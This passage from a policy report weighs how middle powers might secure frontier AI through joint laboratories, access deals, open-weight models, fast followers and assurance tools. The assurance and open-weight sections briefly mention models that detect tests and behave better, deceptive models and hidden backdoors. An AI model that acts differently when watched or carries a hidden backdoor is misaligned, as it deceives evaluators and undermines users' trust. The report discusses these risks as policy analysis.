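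The computing time equals about 11,400 chips running all year, roughly half as many as Jupiter has. If they were H100s at 40% utilisation, they could do 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year. EFAI would have 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ of those for final training runs if it gave them the same share as the three developers that Epoch AI studied. That is two to six times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, so a good team could train a respectable model behind the frontier. But EFAI's founders want it to look beyond language models and pursue ideas too slow for venture capital, so it may never train one.

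The Grand Challenge is closer to a conventional model project. The Commission launched it in February 2026 to fund a single winner (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The rules called for a model with more than 400 billion weights (Digital Watch, *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*).

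A frontier model needs more than size, and the computing time awarded to the consortium is small, although Domyn describes it as one of the largest single allocations the EU has ever granted. If EU supercomputers had 100,000 H100s, about four times as many chips as Jupiter has, the consortium's share would be 2,500 chips. Those could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. Training 400 billion active weights on ten trillion tokens would use more than three quarters of that, leaving little for experiments or reinforcement learning.

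The alliance between Canada and Germany involves only two governments. Both fund LawZero, which already existed, so neither has had to negotiate over how to run a new laboratory. The alliance is the only one of the three whose purpose is to develop a safe-by-design method.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), whose contributors include the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, is less enthusiastic about a European frontier model. It treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. It discusses building a European model, but gives priority to securing access to foreign ones because a successful European project would cost so much. The strategy also sets a target of 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner…* That would be about three times Europe's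 present share, and enough to keep the option of a European model open.

### Keeping members from leaving

Leicht expects the United States to offer individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls if they leave the joint project. To discourage them from accepting, he proposes that they hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure access at the start, and forfeit their stake if they leave.

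Suppose a member has pledged €20 billion and paid half. It thinks the project has a 30% chance of success, which would make its stake worth €40 billion, so the stake's expected value is €12 billion. Since the member still owes €10 billion, staying is worth only €2 billion, and an American offer worth slightly more than that would tempt it away. If it had paid everything at the start, the offer would have to exceed €12 billion.

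Paying in advance also makes a bad project harder to stop. The members could put the money into a joint account and release each instalment by majority vote. A majority could then end the project, but no single member could take back its share. Chips are harder to commit than money, because a government can change the law and keep a data centre it hosts. In Belfield's design the chips are all in the United States, so allies could leave the project but could not take the chips with them.

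Airbus survived the British government's withdrawal in 1969, which came after Rolls-Royce had won a contract to supply engines for a competing American airliner. The British company Hawker Siddeley stayed in at its own expense and designed the wings, and Britain rejoined ten years later. This supports tying companies and staff, as well as governments, into a joint project. However, an AI project could not wait ten years for a partner to return.

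### Votes, work shares and shrinking budgets

Unanimity becomes impractical as a partnership grows. If each member had a 95% chance of approving a proposal, independently of the others, ten members would all agree 60% of the time and 27 members only 25% of the time. Belfield also considers simple majorities and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks the US would refuse any system that let other members outvote it.

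The *Blueprint* proposes that governments supervise appointed leaders who can act without asking them each time. CERN has worked this way for decades, with a director-general who runs the laboratory and a council that approves the budget and major plans. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, is a warning of how slowly a joint project can move. Its seven members signed their agreement in 2006, and in 2024 its managers said research would start in 2034.

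Even two friendly governments can be slow. Canada and Germany took seven months to go from naming LawZero as a possible area of cooperation to announcing funding, and in that time the best AI model in the world can become ordinary.

Governments also want jobs and contracts in return for their money. ITER's members make many of the reactor's parts, which spreads the work but means engineers must fit together components from factories on several continents. Airbus had a similar problem with its A380 airliner when German and French teams used different versions of the same design software. The wiring did not fit, and deliveries slipped by about two years.

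Abecassis and colleagues propose having fewer core sites than member states, so that enough researchers work in one place, and letting other members contribute in kind. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest that Sweden could offer low-carbon electricity and talent. This division makes sense because it is easier to supply power and data from a distance than to run part of a training program that way. Leicht would spread the company over several cities to suit recruits and share the tax revenue. That might win votes, but every extra office makes it harder for the researchers to work as one team.

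European projects may fail most often because their budgets are too small for their stated aims. Leicht accuses the European Commission of repeatedly weakening good ideas, including the gigafactories. He thinks a partnership should either fund a real attempt at the frontier or not try, because a second-best model would not protect anyone if the US cut off access. The *Blueprint* argues instead that even a project that fell short would bring researchers home and leave behind useful data and infrastructure.

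EFAI's budget fits Leicht's complaint, at least if EFAI is judged as a frontier project. Europe can find larger sums when more countries share the spending. *Europe’s billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU states launched a programme of over €10 billion for industrial AI in September 2026. That is about ten times EFAI's starting budget, but averages only a little over €500 million per country. Leicht's rule makes sense for a model meant to replace American ones, but it would be a bad rule for safe-by-design research, where a few hundred million euros could show whether the next billion is worth spending.

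### Secrets among partners

Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers protect their methods mainly through secrecy rather than patents. A partnership has to share those secrets among its members without letting them leak further. Belfield uses a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, in which only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop determined foreign states. No AI company had reached level 3 in 2024.

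At the top security levels, laboratory staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, accept checks on their finances and private lives, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Belfield expects this to slow research and discourage recruits. The countries running a multinational laboratory would also have to decide whether to accept each other's security clearances.

His remedy is to keep the chips in one country and let its security services protect them. The United States and its closest allies have long shared intelligence, which shows that governments can keep secrets together. But one person can be enough to lose them, as when Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union.

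A safe-by-design partnership would want to publish its training method so that other developers could adopt it, but protect the weights of any model capable of serious harm. EFAI promises open science, which suits the first aim but would be risky if its models became as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

### Use against rivals or citizens

Belfield argues that a joint project is harder to misuse than a national one, because several governments would have to know about a dangerous plan and go along with it. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a model from everyone else. But they also promise members stronger armed forces, and Leicht compares his company to a defence contractor. Members could well agree to use the model against a common rival, and several governments might want the same surveillance tools.

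Belfield describes a technical safeguard as part of a separate agreement on chips. The chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. Similarly, when Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles from 1959 to 1963, launching one took both a British and an American key. Such a lock on chips could prevent secret training, but it would not control what a member did with a finished model.

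Control over how the model is used depends on where its weights are kept. Belfield suggests either running the model centrally for all members or sending the weights to licensed organisations in each country, much as an enrichment plant supplies uranium to power stations. Inspectors would then check that nobody copied the model or fine-tuned it for dangerous purposes. Guarding weights would be harder than guarding uranium, since a thief can copy weights without removing anything.

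Running the model centrally protects citizens better than giving each member a copy, because the partnership could record and refuse requests. But it also lets partners cut a member off, which is the kind of dependence members joined to escape. A project might compromise by giving each member its own copy for ordinary public services and keeping the most dangerous abilities on shared machines.

Scientist AI's guardrail would fit the central arrangement. The members could write into their treaty which harms it must check for, including harm to their own citizens, and how much risk to allow. They could require a unanimous vote to allow more risk. The guardrail would apply to every government's requests as long as the weights stayed on shared machines, but a member with its own copy could run the model without it.

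## Cheaper alternatives to building a frontier model

A country that joins a multinational laboratory will wait years for a model that may never reach the frontier. In the meantime, it has cheaper ways to pursue what supporters want from a national model: secure access, a say over safety, bargaining power and an economic return.

### Reliability tools without a model

The strongest advocates of selling trust instead of models are in Britain. *Assuring growth* (2024), from the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, calls the potential to develop safe AI "perhaps the UK's major comparative advantage". It argues that Britain should aim to win a large share of the market for assurance technology, which includes reliability tools. The UK Sovereign AI Fund, a state venture fund, argues that Britain "does not need to build every model" because it can set the conditions under which people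 trust them. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the industry body techUK, claims that Britain's assurance market is already larger, relative to its economy, than those of America, Germany and France.

Testing a model costs much less than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national capacity to evaluate models, including staff training, costs tens of millions of dollars a year. Suppose a foreign AI agent does something seriously harmful in one task out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would have about a 10% chance of catching it, and a test of 30,000 tasks would have a 95% chance. British testers paid about £65 for each full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. At that price, 30,000 tasks would cost about £2 million, which most governments could afford. However, the result would mean little if the model detected the test and behaved better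 than usual.

Evaluators also depend on developers' cooperation. According to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, the British government found that evaluators struggle to get information, recruit skilled staff and keep up with new capabilities. A guardrail requires less cooperation because it only needs access to an agent's proposed actions. A hospital could install one on its own network and would need nothing from OpenAI except the agent.

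Finding buyers may be harder. BCS's *What is AI assurance* reports that many companies do not fully understand the risks of AI or the value of checking it. People in the field told the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, that companies have too little reason to pay for assurance without regulation and liability rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. One of them favoured compulsory audits. A government could, for example, require an independent audit before a bank uses an AI agent. Foreign developers that wanted to sell to banks would then have a reason to give auditors access.

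Good evaluators can also give a country some standing abroad. After the UK AI Security Institute showed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, other governments asked to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht considers it "untenable" to think that middle powers can substantially influence how American and Chinese developers build their models. He would rather see safety experts help their own countries prepare for misuse and economic disruption.

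Supporters of a full model think tools come too late in the process. Jonathan Barry, in Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, writes that Canadians need an assurance that AI systems "will be designed from the ground up to be safe". Testers cannot retrain a deceptive model. A guardrail is only as trustworthy as the model inside it, which is why LawZero wants to build a new kind of model. Tools also cannot help if a foreign government has switched off the model they were meant to check.

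That last objection rules out a tools-only strategy for a country that mainly fears being cut off. A country that worries about what AI agents do in its hospitals has more to gain from one. The economic return is less certain because developers could include their own monitors for free, although BCS describes focus groups whose members distrusted checks carried out only by profit-seeking developers.

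### Guaranteed access to foreign models

A customer with an ordinary subscription has little protection if the developer raises its prices or withdraws a model. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, argues that middle powers should import frontier AI, but under agreements that their governments negotiate with the developers. Such an agreement would supply the government directly and set minimum terms for private companies. He matches each risk with a different remedy:

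| Risk | What the supplier does | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | Raises prices or offers a weaker model | Software that lets users switch to another model |
| Short supply | Gives scarce computing power to other customers or its own training runs | Data centres in several countries, including some at home |
| Cut-off | Stops serving the country | Secure domestic systems for national security, and a weaker model from an ally as a fallback |

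The table lists the remedies from least to most expensive. He warns governments against building a whole national AI industry out of worry about prices.

*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, recommends that governments demand multi-year contracts with a minimum amount of computing power for priority sectors, stable prices, emergency access, the right to audit the supplier and a promise not to interrupt the service. Neighbouring countries could bargain together for a better deal.

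These clauses would help against a greedy supplier, but not in a case like June 2026, when Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers and the US government stopped it. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a provider cannot reverse a withdrawal that the law requires, and that customers usually have no claim under their contracts.

Another proposal is to trade data centres for access to models. According to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of a podcast interview, a country would build data centres quickly and let American companies run models in them. In return, any model on sale in the United States would have to be on sale in that country too. Leicht would rather sign this deal with companies than with Washington, because a trade dispute could sink a treaty and companies with money at stake would lobby against a cut-off. But in June Anthropic switched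 Fable 5 off for Americans as well, so it could have kept such a promise and still left foreign customers without the model for the 18 days.

Only the US government can promise not to order a cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies, as they do for supplies of energy and weapons. The United Arab Emirates accepted export controls and limits on its work with China in exchange for access to advanced American computing power. Chatham House describes a more extreme option, in which a country commits fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access and lower costs.

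Either the administration that made such a promise or a later one could break it. During the June cut-off, Leicht wrote that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI", although he still thought access deals were the most realistic course. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* leaves open what arrangements could guarantee long-term access.

Satellite navigation shows that a promise may do little to reassure an ally. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, and Russia and China built theirs. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. However, Galileo had to match a service that changed slowly, whereas a national AI model would compete with models that improve every few months.

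Middle powers could try bargaining before they build a frontier model. *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht's $500 billion plan, proposes that they pool their positions in the AI supply chain and use them to negotiate for access. Success would save them the $500 billion, and if the coalition fell apart, they would learn before spending that money that it could not have managed a joint laboratory either.

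Negotiating first makes sense as long as the delay doesn't raise the cost of building a model too much. Suppose the talks have a 40% chance of success and the coalition will build a model if they fail. The expected cost of building then falls from $500 billion to $300 billion. But if a year of failed talks doubled the cost of building, the expected cost would rise to $600 billion. At these odds, negotiating first saves money only if the delay raises the cost by less than two-thirds.

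Access agreements give a country the best models and let it spend its money on using them, which Song and colleagues consider the main source of economic value. But these agreements give the country very little say over safety beyond any audit rights they include.

### Running open-weight models at home

A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it without anyone's permission. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, so they would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes much more hardware, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together. Leicht estimates $92,000 to $100,000 per B200 chip, including the data centre, so 64 of them would cost about $6 million. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough capacity for government and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds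 of millions of dollars.

Britain is starting on a much smaller scale. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced a £2 million contract with Doubleword, which will give the government access to leading open-weight models on British computers for 18 months. Doubleword hopes to halve the cost of each unit of output. Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces replace one supplier's AI model with another's without rebuilding the systems around it.

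Chinese companies may stop publishing their best models, and Washington could restrict the use of those already published. In July 2026, after reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, an association of small technology companies wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and member companies to oppose limits on publishing weights. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a statement defending open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models is risky. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

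The small companies wanted the rules to distinguish between using a service that a Chinese company operates and running downloaded weights at home, which need not send any data to China. The legal risk is modest if governments accept that distinction. Otherwise, the United States could control both an allied country's main supply and its fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend keeping local copies of the weights and enough chips to run them, instead of relying on a website or cloud company to provide them later.

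Stored weights go out of date. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier. If no better open-weight model appeared over the next year, a country that had saved a copy would by then be about 15 months behind. Fine-tuning could teach the model about new software flaws but would probably not close much of the gap. Chatham House warns that relying on open models may still be a form of dependence.

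Running a model domestically gives a country more influence over safety than an access agreement does, because its engineers can fine-tune the model and record everything it does. Hidden backdoors remain a danger, and Song and colleagues add that some models may suggest insecure code to users in a rival country. A ministry could accept these risks for translating documents but not for writing the software that runs a power grid.

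### The case for and against a fast follower

A government could instead pay for a domestic model that stays a few months behind the leaders. Leicht thinks this solves the wrong problem. If the US government withholds the best models and those models give their users a decisive advantage, a second-best model will not protect anyone. If foreigners can still buy the best models, a country does better to import them and spend its money on putting them to use.

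He also expects it to become harder to keep up with the leading developers if they stop giving the public access to their best models. Followers could then no longer train on those models' answers, or even see what the models can do.

The cost of following the frontier would also grow with the leading developers' budgets. If it stayed at a tenth of Anthropic's spending on computing, it would have risen from about $0.7 billion in 2025 to nearly $4 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Z.ai has stayed close for much less, but in *Import Imperatives* Leicht worries that most of the revenue will go to the developers at the front, which would leave followers to burn through more and more cash.

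He also sees a political danger. A minister who has put a few hundred million dollars into a national champion will be tempted to give it another year or two and make others use its products in the meantime. He complains that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of meetings trying to log in to a domestic version of Zoom that does not work, then make a phone call instead.

The argument is convincing if access is either completely open or permanently closed. Between those extremes, Leicht concedes that fast followers slightly weaken American developers' bargaining position, provide secure access for uses that do not need a frontier model, and let users train a model on private data. In *Import Imperatives* he also suggests that European countries keep Mistral as a joint fallback in case of a cut-off, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that a follower would not help if one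 happened.

The two positions are compatible only if much of a country's work can continue on a weaker model. Woodward and Rogoyski, who call a lagging model "a floor, not parity", think it can. They say that in cyber defence, sorting through logs, deciding which flaws to fix first and reviewing code often do not require the best model.

#### Temporary cut-offs

A follower could be useful during a short interruption, but it has to compete with free models. Suppose losing the best foreign model costs a country $50 million a day and a domestic follower would prevent 60% of that loss. Over 18 days it would save $540 million. If a stored open-weight model would prevent 50% of the loss anyway, the follower would save only $90 million more. At that rate, a follower that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself only if cut-offs lasted 200 days a year. Without a usable open-weight model, it would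 pay for itself after about 33 days of cut-offs a year.

#### Confidential government work

Secrecy is a better reason to run a model domestically than to train one. A tax office can fine-tune an open-weight model on citizens' records without sending the records abroad, so it gains little from a domestically trained model unless that model is better at the job. An intelligence agency that fears a hidden backdoor in a foreign model has a stronger case for training one domestically.

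#### Safety research

Leicht's dilemma does not concern a model's value as an experiment. Researchers studying how training affects honesty need to control the training from the start, which they cannot do with a finished open-weight model. A nine-month lag hardly matters for this purpose. If a new training objective made a model of that standard more honest without making it less capable, OpenAI and Anthropic would have good reason to take notice, probably more than if the result came from a model with ten billion weights.

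A government could do this research without a permanent fast follower. It could pay for one large experimental model after the small ones had succeeded, publish the results and then decide whether to continue. The model would not have to attract customers, so the government would not need to make civil servants use it.

### Investing in companies and the supply chain

Britain's Sovereign AI Fund has £500 million for start-ups and usually invests between £1 million and £10 million in each. It also offers fast-track visas and up to a million hours of chip time per company on public supercomputers. At 40% utilisation, a million hours on chips like the H100 would allow about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a quarter of the computation Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, enough for a start-up to train a useful small model but not a frontier one.

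The Fund invests in computing hardware, new kinds of AI model, health, scientific discovery, and safety and assurance. Its first investment was in Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure. According to the UK government, six other start-ups received supercomputer time at the same time, and the Fund got a right of first refusal on some future investments. In November 2026 it backed the chip designer Fractile in a funding round worth more than £500 million. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) says the investment will reduce reliance on overseas supply chains and bring more of the profits from British inventions to British workers.

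The size of the stake is secret because the Fund does not comment on individual sums (DSIT, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, 2026). If the Fund paid £10 million, the top of its usual range, it would own about 0.2% of a company worth £5 billion. It would gain £20 million if Fractile tripled in value, but it could not stop a foreign company from buying the rest. DeepMind, for example, began in London and now belongs to Google's parent company. Chatham House recommends giving governments the power to block foreign purchases of important AI companies, which would protect the country's position better than a tiny shareholding.

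Companies in the AI supply chain could also give a country bargaining power. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) gives the example of photonics, the use of light to carry data between AI chips. French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each make different parts, and the school hopes that countries which depend on one another will have less reason to cut each other off. This works only while the parts are hard to replace, and a chip designer like Fractile would probably still depend on Taiwanese factories.

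#### Why Australia may not need its own model

Australian analysts have made the clearest case for this kind of specialisation. The United States Studies Centre argues that Australia should not try to build a frontier model. It expects training one to cost more than US$1 billion by 2027 and sees few natural advantages to help Australia catch up. It would prefer public money to go to critical minerals, data centres and specialised training data. The Lowy Institute's *Australia doesn't need to win the AI race* similarly advises governments to find a part of the industry where their country can become world-class.

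The Centre thinks Australia will have to work to secure access to frontier models. Australia waited two months for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Centre wants either priority for trusted allies or a rule that only security agencies and vetted organisations receive the most powerful models. It also wants independent experts to examine the evidence before the United States blocks a model over a flaw in its safeguards. Those experts could include Australia's new AI Safety Institute, whose testers would then also help the country bargain for access.

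This is a strong argument against Australia building a model alone, but a weaker one against building one with other countries. Leicht includes Australia in his proposed coalition partly because it would be a good place for data centres, which the Centre would invest in anyway.

Singapore has its own model for Southeast Asian languages, SEA-LION, but its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in May 2026 that the country "will not, and cannot" outspend the biggest spenders on AI, according to GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride is the way* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise says that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of the industry, but that they still need enough capacity of their own.

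### Combining the options

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mixture. Governments would negotiate for continued access, buy the forms of control they can afford and share some of the cost with their neighbours. The table gives their rough prices:

| What a country buys | Cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at home to run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to foreign models |
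| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Open-weight models fine-tuned for national needs | Less than $10 million per model | Languages and subjects that foreign developers neglect |
| Testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use AI systems |

A country would spend $290 million over four years if it bought $150 million worth of computers, fine-tuned four models at $5 million each and spent $30 million a year on testing. That is about a third more than Canada and Germany have committed to LawZero. The country would get working systems, but not a new way to train models.

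Woodward and Rogoyski also want organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of withdrawing its models in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that both withdraw that year is 1%. If both suppliers are American and a single US government order could cover them, the chance could be close to 10%. For the most advanced models, the second country would have to be China, which many defence ministries would not accept, so a reserve model matters more to them. Organisations should practise switching to their reserve model before they need it.

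Even the United States takes some of these precautions. In June 2026 it told its national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of the systems built around them.

This strategy would make a cut-off less harmful but could not give a country's cyber defenders the best model during one. Woodward and Rogoyski accept this and say Britain's remaining exposure is mainly a matter for diplomats. They also think a country with little money would almost certainly gain more security today by fixing ordinary weaknesses in its computer systems than by training a model.

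The strategy's bigger omission is research into how to train safer models. A country that follows it learns to test, contain and operate whatever models it can obtain, on the assumption that others will build them. A country that doubts current training methods could add small safe-by-design experiments at a similar cost without committing to a frontier model.

The last table compares the options by what each would contribute to the four aims.

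| Option | Secure access | Say over safety | Bargaining power | Economic return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability tools | None | Can find faults and block actions, but not retrain the model | Some, if developers and allies want the testers' help | Possible, especially if the law requires audits |
| Access agreements | Good against price rises, weak against a government order | Audit rights at most | Uses existing leverage | Good if companies make wide use of the best models |
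| Open-weight models at home | Good for stored models, uncertain for new ones | Can fine-tune and monitor, but may miss hidden behaviour | Some, as a fallback | Moderate, mainly from cheaper and local services |
| Fast follower | Useful mainly if open-weight models are unavailable or untrusted | Full control over its own model | Some, as a fallback | Doubtful if customers prefer the frontier |
| Companies and supply chain | Little directly | Little, except through safety companies | Strong only if buyers have no substitute | Potentially high, but risky |
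| Layered strategy | Softens a cut-off without preventing it | Testing and containment, but no control over training | Some, from fallbacks and joint negotiation | Moderate, mainly from wider use of AI |
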